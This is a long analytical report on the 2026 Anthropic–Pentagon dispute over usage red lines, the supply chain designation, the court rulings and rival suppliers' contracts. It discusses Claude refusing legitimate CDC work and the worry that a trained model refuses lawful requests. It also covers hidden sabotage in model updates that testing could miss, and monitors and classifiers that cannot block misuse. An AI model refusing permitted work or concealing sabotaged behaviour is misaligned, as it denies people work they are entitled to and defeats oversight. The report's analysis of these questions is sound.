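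The usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of machines that choose and kill people without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce either ban by technical means or see whether the military was complying.

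The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and then signed the July 2025 contract.

### From GenAI.mil to the ultimatum

According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its other case, the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, when the two sides began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The platform gives the department's 3 million personnel access to commercial AI models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon said it would let no company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", a line that Judge Lin quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for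 Preliminary Injunction*.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

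On 9 January Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the demand department-wide policy. His AI strategy memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. This probably left Michael less room to compromise, because any concession to Anthropic would be an exception to the secretary's order, and other suppliers could ask for the same.

Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for a hard line against democracies abusing AI. Michael told reporters in early February that a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things".

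Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, was there, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

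Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted.

### Six days

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that the government's lawyers later stopped defending. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

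The written reasons came after Hegseth's announcement. On Monday 2 March, one business day later, Michael, who had also been the department's negotiator, signed a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Later that day Anthropic received the letters notifying it that it was a supply chain risk.

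No deal followed. Judge Lin set aside one version of the designation in August 2026, and an appeals court upheld another in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum, which called Anthropic a hostile party. If he believed on Monday that the company might sabotage military systems, he should not have been trying to buy from it on Wednesday. The email makes more sense if the designation was partly a bargaining tool that Michael still hoped would work.

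### The Pentagon's threat model

The Pentagon's best argument is that a contractual ban could make a tool unusable in the middle of an operation, without any hostility or action on Anthropic's part. Suppose an air defence unit wants a model to help shoot down many incoming missiles and aircraft faster than a person can approve each shot. Some of the aircraft may have crews. An officer would have to ask whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and the answer would depend on a phrase that Anthropic insisted on. Asking would take time, even if the answer were no.

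The Pentagon also feared what Anthropic might build into later models. Labs replace their models every few months, so a buyer has to trust the developer again each time. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". In the other case, one of them, Sharon Swingle, warned the judges of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic had already added two conditions and could add more. But Swingle's argument would apply to any supplier with strong views, and Anthropic had given up most of its conditions during the talks.

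The Pentagon also argued that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, since Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, an elected president commands the forces, and nobody elected Amodei. Trump complained that Anthropic was trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the argument more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

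This argument is strongest if only a few labs can supply the best models. If all of them adopted the same red lines, those lines would work much like a law that nobody had voted for. The argument is weaker while the Pentagon has other suppliers, as Hegseth said it did, because every seller sets terms and a buyer who dislikes them can usually go elsewhere. The department's own lawyers mostly decide what counts as lawful, often in secret, so an "any lawful use" clause gives voters less control than it seems to.

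The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the red lines would have restricted it little in practice. It was mainly refusing to give an outsider the right to hold it to a limit.

### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic gives different arguments for its two red lines. Its argument on autonomous weapons is about reliability. Models like Claude sometimes make things up or misjudge a situation, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. Amodei called some uses "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

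Rare targets cause the same problem here as they did for the nuclear filter, except that a weapon's false alarms can kill. Suppose a model classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly, and a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which ten are enemy launchers. The model will flag about ten launchers and 100 harmless vehicles. A human analyst can check the 110 images and discard most of the mistakes. A weapon that fired on every flagged vehicle would hit about ten harmless vehicles for every launcher. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a flaw could affect a whole force at once.

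Those figures are invented, and the real ones matter a lot. The Pentagon could answer that it tests weapons before using them, and that a tested machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. Anthropic knows more than the military about how Claude fails, but less about how soldiers fail. Its ban covers all lethal autonomy, including any uses where testing might show that Claude makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. Still, the company did not claim the ban should be permanent, since a better model would remove the reason for it.

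The main reason for the ban on mass surveillance would apply even to a model that worked well. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible in watching Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also raised a concern about reliability, arguing that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

If the law has a gap, a private contract is a poor substitute for a statute, because it binds only one customer's use of one company's product and the public may never see it. That is a good reason for Congress to fill the gap, but a weaker reason for making Anthropic sell its model for the purpose in the meantime.

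### A lawful purchase of location data

Some apps record a phone's location and sell the data to brokers, who resell it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but some agencies have concluded that they can buy similar data without one. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a year of data on a million American phones, and its lawyers approve the purchase.

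A million phones that each report their position every ten minutes produce about 53 billion points a year. An analyst might need five minutes to work out from one phone's data where its owner sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor. At that rate, analyzing every phone would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of one person's working time. If a model takes 30 seconds per phone, 1,000 copies running at once could finish in a little over eight hours.

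This is the sort of change Amodei meant. Nobody had to forbid the full analysis when it took 40 years of labour, because hardly anyone would have paid for it.

What the office could ask Claude to do depends on the clause:

| Request | Under "any lawful use" | Under Anthropic's red line |
|---|---|---|
| Trace three phones that belong to suspected foreign agents | Allowed | Almost certainly allowed |
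| List every phone that visited a certain embassy during the year | Allowed, if the lawyers find a valid purpose | Unclear |
| Profile the owners of all million phones | Allowed, if the lawyers find a valid purpose | Banned |

The department has its own rules on intelligence about Americans, so its lawyers would not approve everything. But the department can change those rules, and under "any lawful use" its lawyers would also decide how they apply. Under the red line, the profiling would break the contract even if the department's lawyers had approved it.

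The middle row shows the weakness in Anthropic's position. "Mass surveillance" has no obvious threshold, and on a classified network the company would never learn of the request, so in practice Pentagon staff would decide what the phrase meant. The red line would not physically stop anyone, but it would still have some effect, since an officer who ignored it would be breaking a written promise and a colleague could report that.

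### Four disputed facts

Michael's memorandum and his later sworn statements contain the factual case against Anthropic, and four of the claims can be tested.

**Altering deployed models.** Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot, and the government did not rebut it. A deployed model does not change by itself. The company cannot access it, shut it down or read the prompts, and can alter its behaviour only by training a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new version before the department approves it.

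Michael repeated the claim in a sworn statement on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. The government's lawyers then said that access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern", and that the real danger was a sabotaged update. Testing could in principle miss such sabotage, because testers can try only a sample of situations and a hidden behaviour might appear in none of them. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier here than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and it pointed to no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with anything. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

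Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. Anthropic denies ever making this demand. Michael later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

Both sides could be describing the same conversation. Anthropic could sincerely see an exception by telephone as a concession, because it allows more than a ban with no exceptions. A commander who needed the exception within minutes would see it as having to ask a company for permission. Michael was right that this would be unworkable in combat, but he described it as though it covered operations in general, when it would have applied only to the two banned uses.

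**The Venezuela operation.** Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers during active military operations, had questioned the use of Claude. Judge Lin's order does not name the operation, which press reports identified as the American raid in Venezuela in January 2026. The evidence does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation was wrong, or was simply asking. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

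A supplier that never asks how the military uses its product will know of fewer dangers to disclose under the rule in *Boyle*. The Pentagon may still reasonably dislike such questions, since its operations are secret for good reasons.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, is the only one of the four cases in which Claude refused to do government work. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, most likely because research on diseases can resemble the work that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are meant to block. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and there is no sign that the CDC thought the refusals were deliberate.

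The incident supports the Pentagon's general worry that a lab's safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, but not the claim that Anthropic is hostile. An "any lawful use" clause would have given the agency grounds for complaint, but it would not have prevented the incident, because the refusals came from the software.

### Why exclusion and compulsion contradict each other

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which assumes that the country needs the company's product, even though he also threatened a supply chain designation, which assumes that using the product is dangerous. The designation law also requires the secretary to find that no milder measure would be enough.

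The two can be partly reconciled. An official might think Claude is essential if unrestricted, but that its restrictions make it dangerous. On that view, either measure would get rid of the restrictions, by forcing Anthropic to remove them or by removing Anthropic.

The Pentagon settled instead on the reason Michael gave in his memorandum, that Anthropic could not be trusted because it might tamper with its models. If that were true, compelling the company to supply them would be especially dangerous, because the Pentagon would then depend on new models from a supplier it had just antagonized. The Pentagon also allowed six months to phase out Claude. The military had practical reasons to keep it for a while, since Maven's targeting software relied on it, but a buyer who expects sabotage does not usually keep the product in its targeting system that long.

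The two measures are consistent as threats, though, because each made refusal more damaging to Anthropic. That is probably the best explanation of why Hegseth raised them together.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours, OpenAI seemed to get terms from the Pentagon close to those Anthropic had failed to get in months. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lists the company's three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

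The contract states these limits with qualifications. According to the excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause bans nothing unless one of these requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit them, and the department can rewrite it. The contract also cites the January 2023 version of that directive as requiring rigorous testing before any such use.

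Anthropic's clause, by comparison, banned lethal autonomy whatever the department's policy said. On weapons, then, the two companies had not secured the same limit.

OpenAI relied more on engineering. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones, which makes it harder to build them into weapons that must work without a connection. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including updatable classifiers, and says this lets it check whether the department is respecting the red lines. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would send engineers to work with the department, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

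OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of labs that had loosened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That was a fair criticism of Claude Gov, whose monitor could not block anything. But keeping a model in the cloud does not stop it from choosing targets for a weapon it can reach over a network. The published excerpts also leave unclear what happens if one of OpenAI's classifiers blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful.

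This arrangement also fits badly with the reasons for excluding Anthropic. In his memorandum, Michael warned of a supplier that could change how its system behaved during operations. Anthropic could not do that, but OpenAI says it can update the classifiers that guard its system. The Pentagon evidently cared less about whether a supplier had technical control than about the terms on which it would use that control. OpenAI had accepted that law and department policy would set the limits, and Anthropic had not.

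Critics soon asked why the Pentagon would accept terms that it had just rejected. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 per cent in the following days, and Claude was for a time the most popular app in the United States, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. In a memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". A news site published the memo on 4 March, and Amodei apologised, as The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo* reported. The government later cited the memo in court, although there is no evidence that officials had seen it when they made the designation.

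In early March Altman said that OpenAI and the department were adding language to the contract that would bar the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a further change to the contract before they could use OpenAI's services.

In the location data example, this would stop the office from profiling a million Americans, since that would be deliberate tracking, and would keep an intelligence office out altogether. The embassy search is again less clear, because the office could say it was looking for foreigners and caught Americans by accident. Under the new language, the limit is also meant to be consistent with existing law, so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. But as written, the limit covers some surveillance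 that may be lawful. If the Pentagon accepted the limit with that meaning, it gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic on surveillance, though not on weapons.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

The public knows less about the other suppliers. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the Pentagon planned to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. If so, Hegseth already had a willing replacement when he met Amodei, though few people thought Grok was as good as Claude.

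Google's April agreement on Gemini accepts any lawful use. According to press accounts, it also covers the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon: the parties agreed that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. They reportedly also agreed that Google could not veto lawful operational decisions and would adjust its safety filters when the government asked. Google could therefore tell its staff that the contract contained limits, but the Pentagon kept the power to interpret them.

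## Two court rulings on the supply chain designation, 2026

On 9 March 2026, five days after the Pentagon's letters arrived, Anthropic sued over its exclusion in two courts. Judge Rita Lin, in northern California, ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it on 25 September. The judges disagreed on some important points, but they were also applying different laws to different orders.

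### Two laws, two courts

On 3 March Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, fearing that the global electronics trade had left military systems open to attack. It lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Just Security describes it as a tailored power to override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology more broadly. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment calls it rarely used.

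Congress required suppliers to file challenges under section 4713 directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and barred other courts from hearing those challenges. Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court, and chose the one in its home district.

Lin and the appeals judges set out the two definitions in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026):

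| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they would do it to | A national security system | Covered information technology |
| The effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
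| Warning the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### One refusal under both definitions

Suppose a supplier tells the Pentagon that the next version of its model will refuse to pick a target unless a person confirms it. The supplier trains the refusal into the model, describes it in the release notes and hands the model over for testing.

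To designate this supplier under section 3252, the Pentagon would have to call it an adversary. Lin read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On her reading, a supplier that announces its product's limits is not a supply chain risk, because a saboteur would hide them. The Pentagon can still decline to buy the new version.

Section 4713 requires only that the supplier be a person. The supplier has changed the product's design in a way that denies the customer one use of it. Whether the section applies then depends on the word "manipulate", which can mean to control something or to control it by unfair means. An announced refusal fits the first meaning but not the second.

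Good arguments support both meanings. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, and this list begins with sabotage and malicious functions. But Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted the law to cover people who were not adversaries.

The neutral meaning would cover a drone whose maker programs it to stay away from airports, and a copier built not to copy banknotes. Only the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that milder measures be unavailable would protect those makers, and judges tend to leave such questions to the secretary.

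If the supplier had hidden the refusal, the Pentagon would have a strong case under both laws, since secrecy is good evidence of hostility. If the supplier had put the limit only in its contract, section 3252 would not apply, and even section 4713 would be hard to apply, because nobody had changed the product. Anthropic's two red lines were contractual limits that it could not enforce technically. The D.C. Circuit therefore relied on something in the model itself to uphold the exclusion.

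### The interim orders

On 26 March Lin blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. Her order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay.

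On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

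From April, one designation was blocked and the other was in force. In August, Lin refused the government even a seven-day pause of her final order because it had obeyed the March order for five months and identified no harm. The other exclusion weakens that reasoning, because while it was in force the Pentagon had little reason to complain about losing the blocked one.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

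Lin decided the case without a trial after finding that the material facts were undisputed. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action without that speech, not just that it could have.

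Officials had supplied much of the evidence. Hegseth accused Anthropic in a public post of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei publicly refused their terms.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years while granting clearances and praising the product. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing would not have removed the danger, so the refusal to sign could not explain the punishment.

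That last step is clever but inconclusive. A refusal can show that a supplier puts its own principles above its customer's wishes, and signing under threat would not change those priorities. Hegseth's ultimatum is harder for the government to explain. He threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused to sign, which makes little sense if he believed the company might poison its models.

The government has more freedom to react to what its employees and contractors say than to what the public says, and courts weigh the speaker's interests against the government's under the *Pickering* test. Lin held that the test did not apply, because barring a company from all federal work and telling other firms to shun it goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose even if the test applied. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer had been "reticent to offer"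 a yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

On due process, Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a "Chinese military company". The judges held that, without a specific reason for urgency, Hesai should have had notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the label took effect. Lin saw no principled basis for giving Anthropic less. Hearing from Anthropic first would also have been useful, since the company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it could interfere with models already in use.

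Besides finding that Anthropic was not an adversary, Lin found that officials had skipped steps required by section 3252 and the Pentagon's own regulations:

- Hegseth wrote that no milder measure would do, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered one.
- He sent identical letters to congressional committees, without the required discussion of alternatives.
- The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. He said that reorganisations had given his office the job, but not that anyone had changed the regulation.

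By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. In her view, Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic relied on *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel mills case, but Lin found that the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

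Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still choose its AI suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, thought Lin gave too little weight to what the military needs from a critical supplier, but he agreed with her that national security can't be "a phrase that ends judicial review".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

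In an opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems, by the department or its contractors, was a risk covered by section 4713. He reasoned that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

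Katsas drew on Anthropic's descriptions of Claude. The company trains the model to follow a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, says this makes the model follow principles that include "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom". Amodei has written that the training gives Claude an identity and values of its own.

The best argument for the exclusion, stronger than any in Michael's memorandum, is that a customer planning a lawful surveillance operation could reasonably wonder whether a model trained to respect privacy would carry it out, even if the contract allowed it. The model might refuse because its training had worked, without anyone at Anthropic intervening or wishing the military harm.

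The majority's reasons don't depend on Anthropic meaning any harm. The company is open about its restrictions and proud of them, but under the words "any person", that did not prevent exclusion.

Labs' replacement of their models also helps the government's case under section 4713, because each new version of Claude is newly trained and may refuse different requests. A decision about Claude's "continued integration" is partly a forecast about models that do not exist yet, so a test that finds no problems in the current version does not settle it.

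The forecast still had little evidence behind it about the military's version, since the refusals Lin discussed came from the CDC's commercial model. The majority let the secretary draw the inference anyway because it thought balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility.

The constitutional claims failed too. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. It asked the Pentagon to reconsider and reported the answer to the court on 4 June, three months after the exclusion began.

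### Judge Henderson's dissent

The government won by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", since a judge who thought it did would have had little reason to dissent on that point.

At the argument on 19 May, she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess it at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

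Outside the court, criticism of the majority's reading centres on the threat Congress had in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The objection is strongest for "manipulate", because both meanings are in ordinary use and a dictionary can't show which one Congress meant. It is weaker for "any person", which is hard to read as "any enemy".

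### Facts, motive and trust

The two courts described some of the same events very differently:

| Subject | Lin | The D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's refusals | A problem with the CDC's commercial model, which Anthropic worked to fix | Evidence that Anthropic's restrictions get in the way of government work |
| The overseas operation | One executive raised a question, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection | A dispute that left the department unsure of the model |
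| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | None before the punishment | Prompt notice, then a fair chance to reply |

Lin's account of the operation is more precise, because "dispute" is a strong word for a question that the chief executive had already answered. But an officer who hears that a supplier has asked about a live mission may become less sure of that supplier, and section 4713 lets the government consider that uncertainty, while section 3252, on Lin's reading, doesn't.

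The courts disagreed about motive partly because they applied different statutes. Section 3252 required the government to show a risk of sabotage by an adversary, but the government said it acted because Anthropic had openly refused to sign. Lin could find no explanation for treating that refusal as a sabotage risk except hostility to what Anthropic had said. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, Anthropic's restrictions are themselves the risk, so the government can lawfully exclude the company for refusing to drop them, without suspecting sabotage.

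The courts also answered slightly different First Amendment questions. In summarising its decision, the majority denied that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for supporting regulation. Lin mainly found that officials were punishing the company for its public criticism during the negotiation. Both could be right about the speech they discussed, but they disagree on the central question of whether the refusal or the publicity caused the exclusion.

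The courts also divided over the argument that AI models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can fully inspect their inner workings. At the May argument, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Fortune (2026) reported that at Lin's hearing in July, the government's lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them.

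The chance that a supplier slips a harmful change past the Pentagon is

*p* × *m*,

where *p* is the chance that the supplier hides one and *m* is the chance that the tests miss it. If tests miss nine hidden changes in ten, they reduce the risk by only a tenth, so the buyer depends mainly on trust. Lin accepted that models are opaque, but *m* is about the same for every lab, and she found no evidence that *p* was higher for Anthropic. The appeals majority was more willing to let the secretary judge how far to trust a supplier.

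A rule that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier for its announced limits gives the next supplier a reason to keep quiet about its own, and undisclosed limits can be hard to find by testing. Suppose a model refuses one prompt in 10,000 on some military subject. Testers who try 3,000 random prompts have about a 26 per cent chance of seeing a refusal, and they need about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. If the supplier tells them which prompts to try, a handful may be enough. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court tried to avoid giving contractors a similar reason to keep quiet by making disclosure a condition of their legal protection.

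Much else in the rulings is compatible. Lin had no power to review the section 4713 exclusion. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only that exclusion, so it did not uphold Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic. The government had conceded that no statute authorised the ban. The Pentagon can obey both courts by keeping Claude out of its own systems without stopping others from dealing with Anthropic.

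### The position at the start of December

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September, a few days after Lin's ruling. The section 4713 exclusion was still in force, so the Pentagon had legal grounds to continue the removal.

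The removal was less complete than the order suggests. In April the White House held talks with Anthropic about collaborating on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was setting up rules so that agencies could use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun using it. The NSA, a Pentagon agency, was still testing military networks with it in August.

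Section 4713 allows this because it doesn't require a department that excludes a supplier to do so everywhere. But the exception weakens the finding that no milder measure was available. If the NSA can use an Anthropic model under its own controls, such controls are a milder measure, at least for some work. The Pentagon's best reply is that looking for software flaws is less dangerous than helping to choose targets, and that a refusal during a network test does much less harm than one during a battle.

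Contractors have less certainty. During the California case, the Justice Department described how far the section 3252 designation reached, and the law firm Wiley listed its statements in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*:

- The designation did not apply where Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project.
- Contractors could use Claude for other customers, including other federal agencies.
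- They could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid that by other means.

Those statements concerned the designation that Lin has since set aside, and they don't settle how far the section 4713 exclusion goes. A contractor that sells the Pentagon a product containing Claude is clearly at risk, because the majority approved the exclusion of Claude from systems that contractors supply. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a contractor whose engineers use Claude to write code but deliver only the code. The chief information officer's memorandum applies the ban to all contracts with defence suppliers, but delivering code that Claude helped to write does not obviously put Claude into the department's systems.

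Some firms may find it easier to stop using Claude altogether. Lawyers at Blank Rome list this among the steps to consider in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Leaving would be expensive for companies that have built Claude into their products, and trade associations told the courts in the spring that members were already having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Anthropic estimated that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related customers if the measures it was challenging in California took effect. Lin has since ruled against those measures, but the section 4713 exclusion remains in force.

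Other suppliers worry that they could be designated next. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. The objection is unsurprising, since the association had supported Anthropic in court with TechNet (2026) and other industry groups. But it is reasonable, because almost every software company limits what its customers may do.

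On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings, including Lin's.

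The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal against her final order would also go to the Ninth Circuit. A ruling there on section 3252 would not contradict the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, since the two sections are worded differently. But a ruling that Hegseth retaliated against Anthropic for its speech would be much harder to reconcile with the September decision, and that question would be the most likely to reach the Supreme Court.

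## The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

While the D.C. Circuit was considering whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, the Commerce Department used export law against the company. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop supplying its two newest models to foreigners, and within five hours no customer anywhere could use them. Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later. By then both sides accepted that someone had got past one of Anthropic's safeguards, but they still disagreed about how much that mattered.

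### Distrust before the launch

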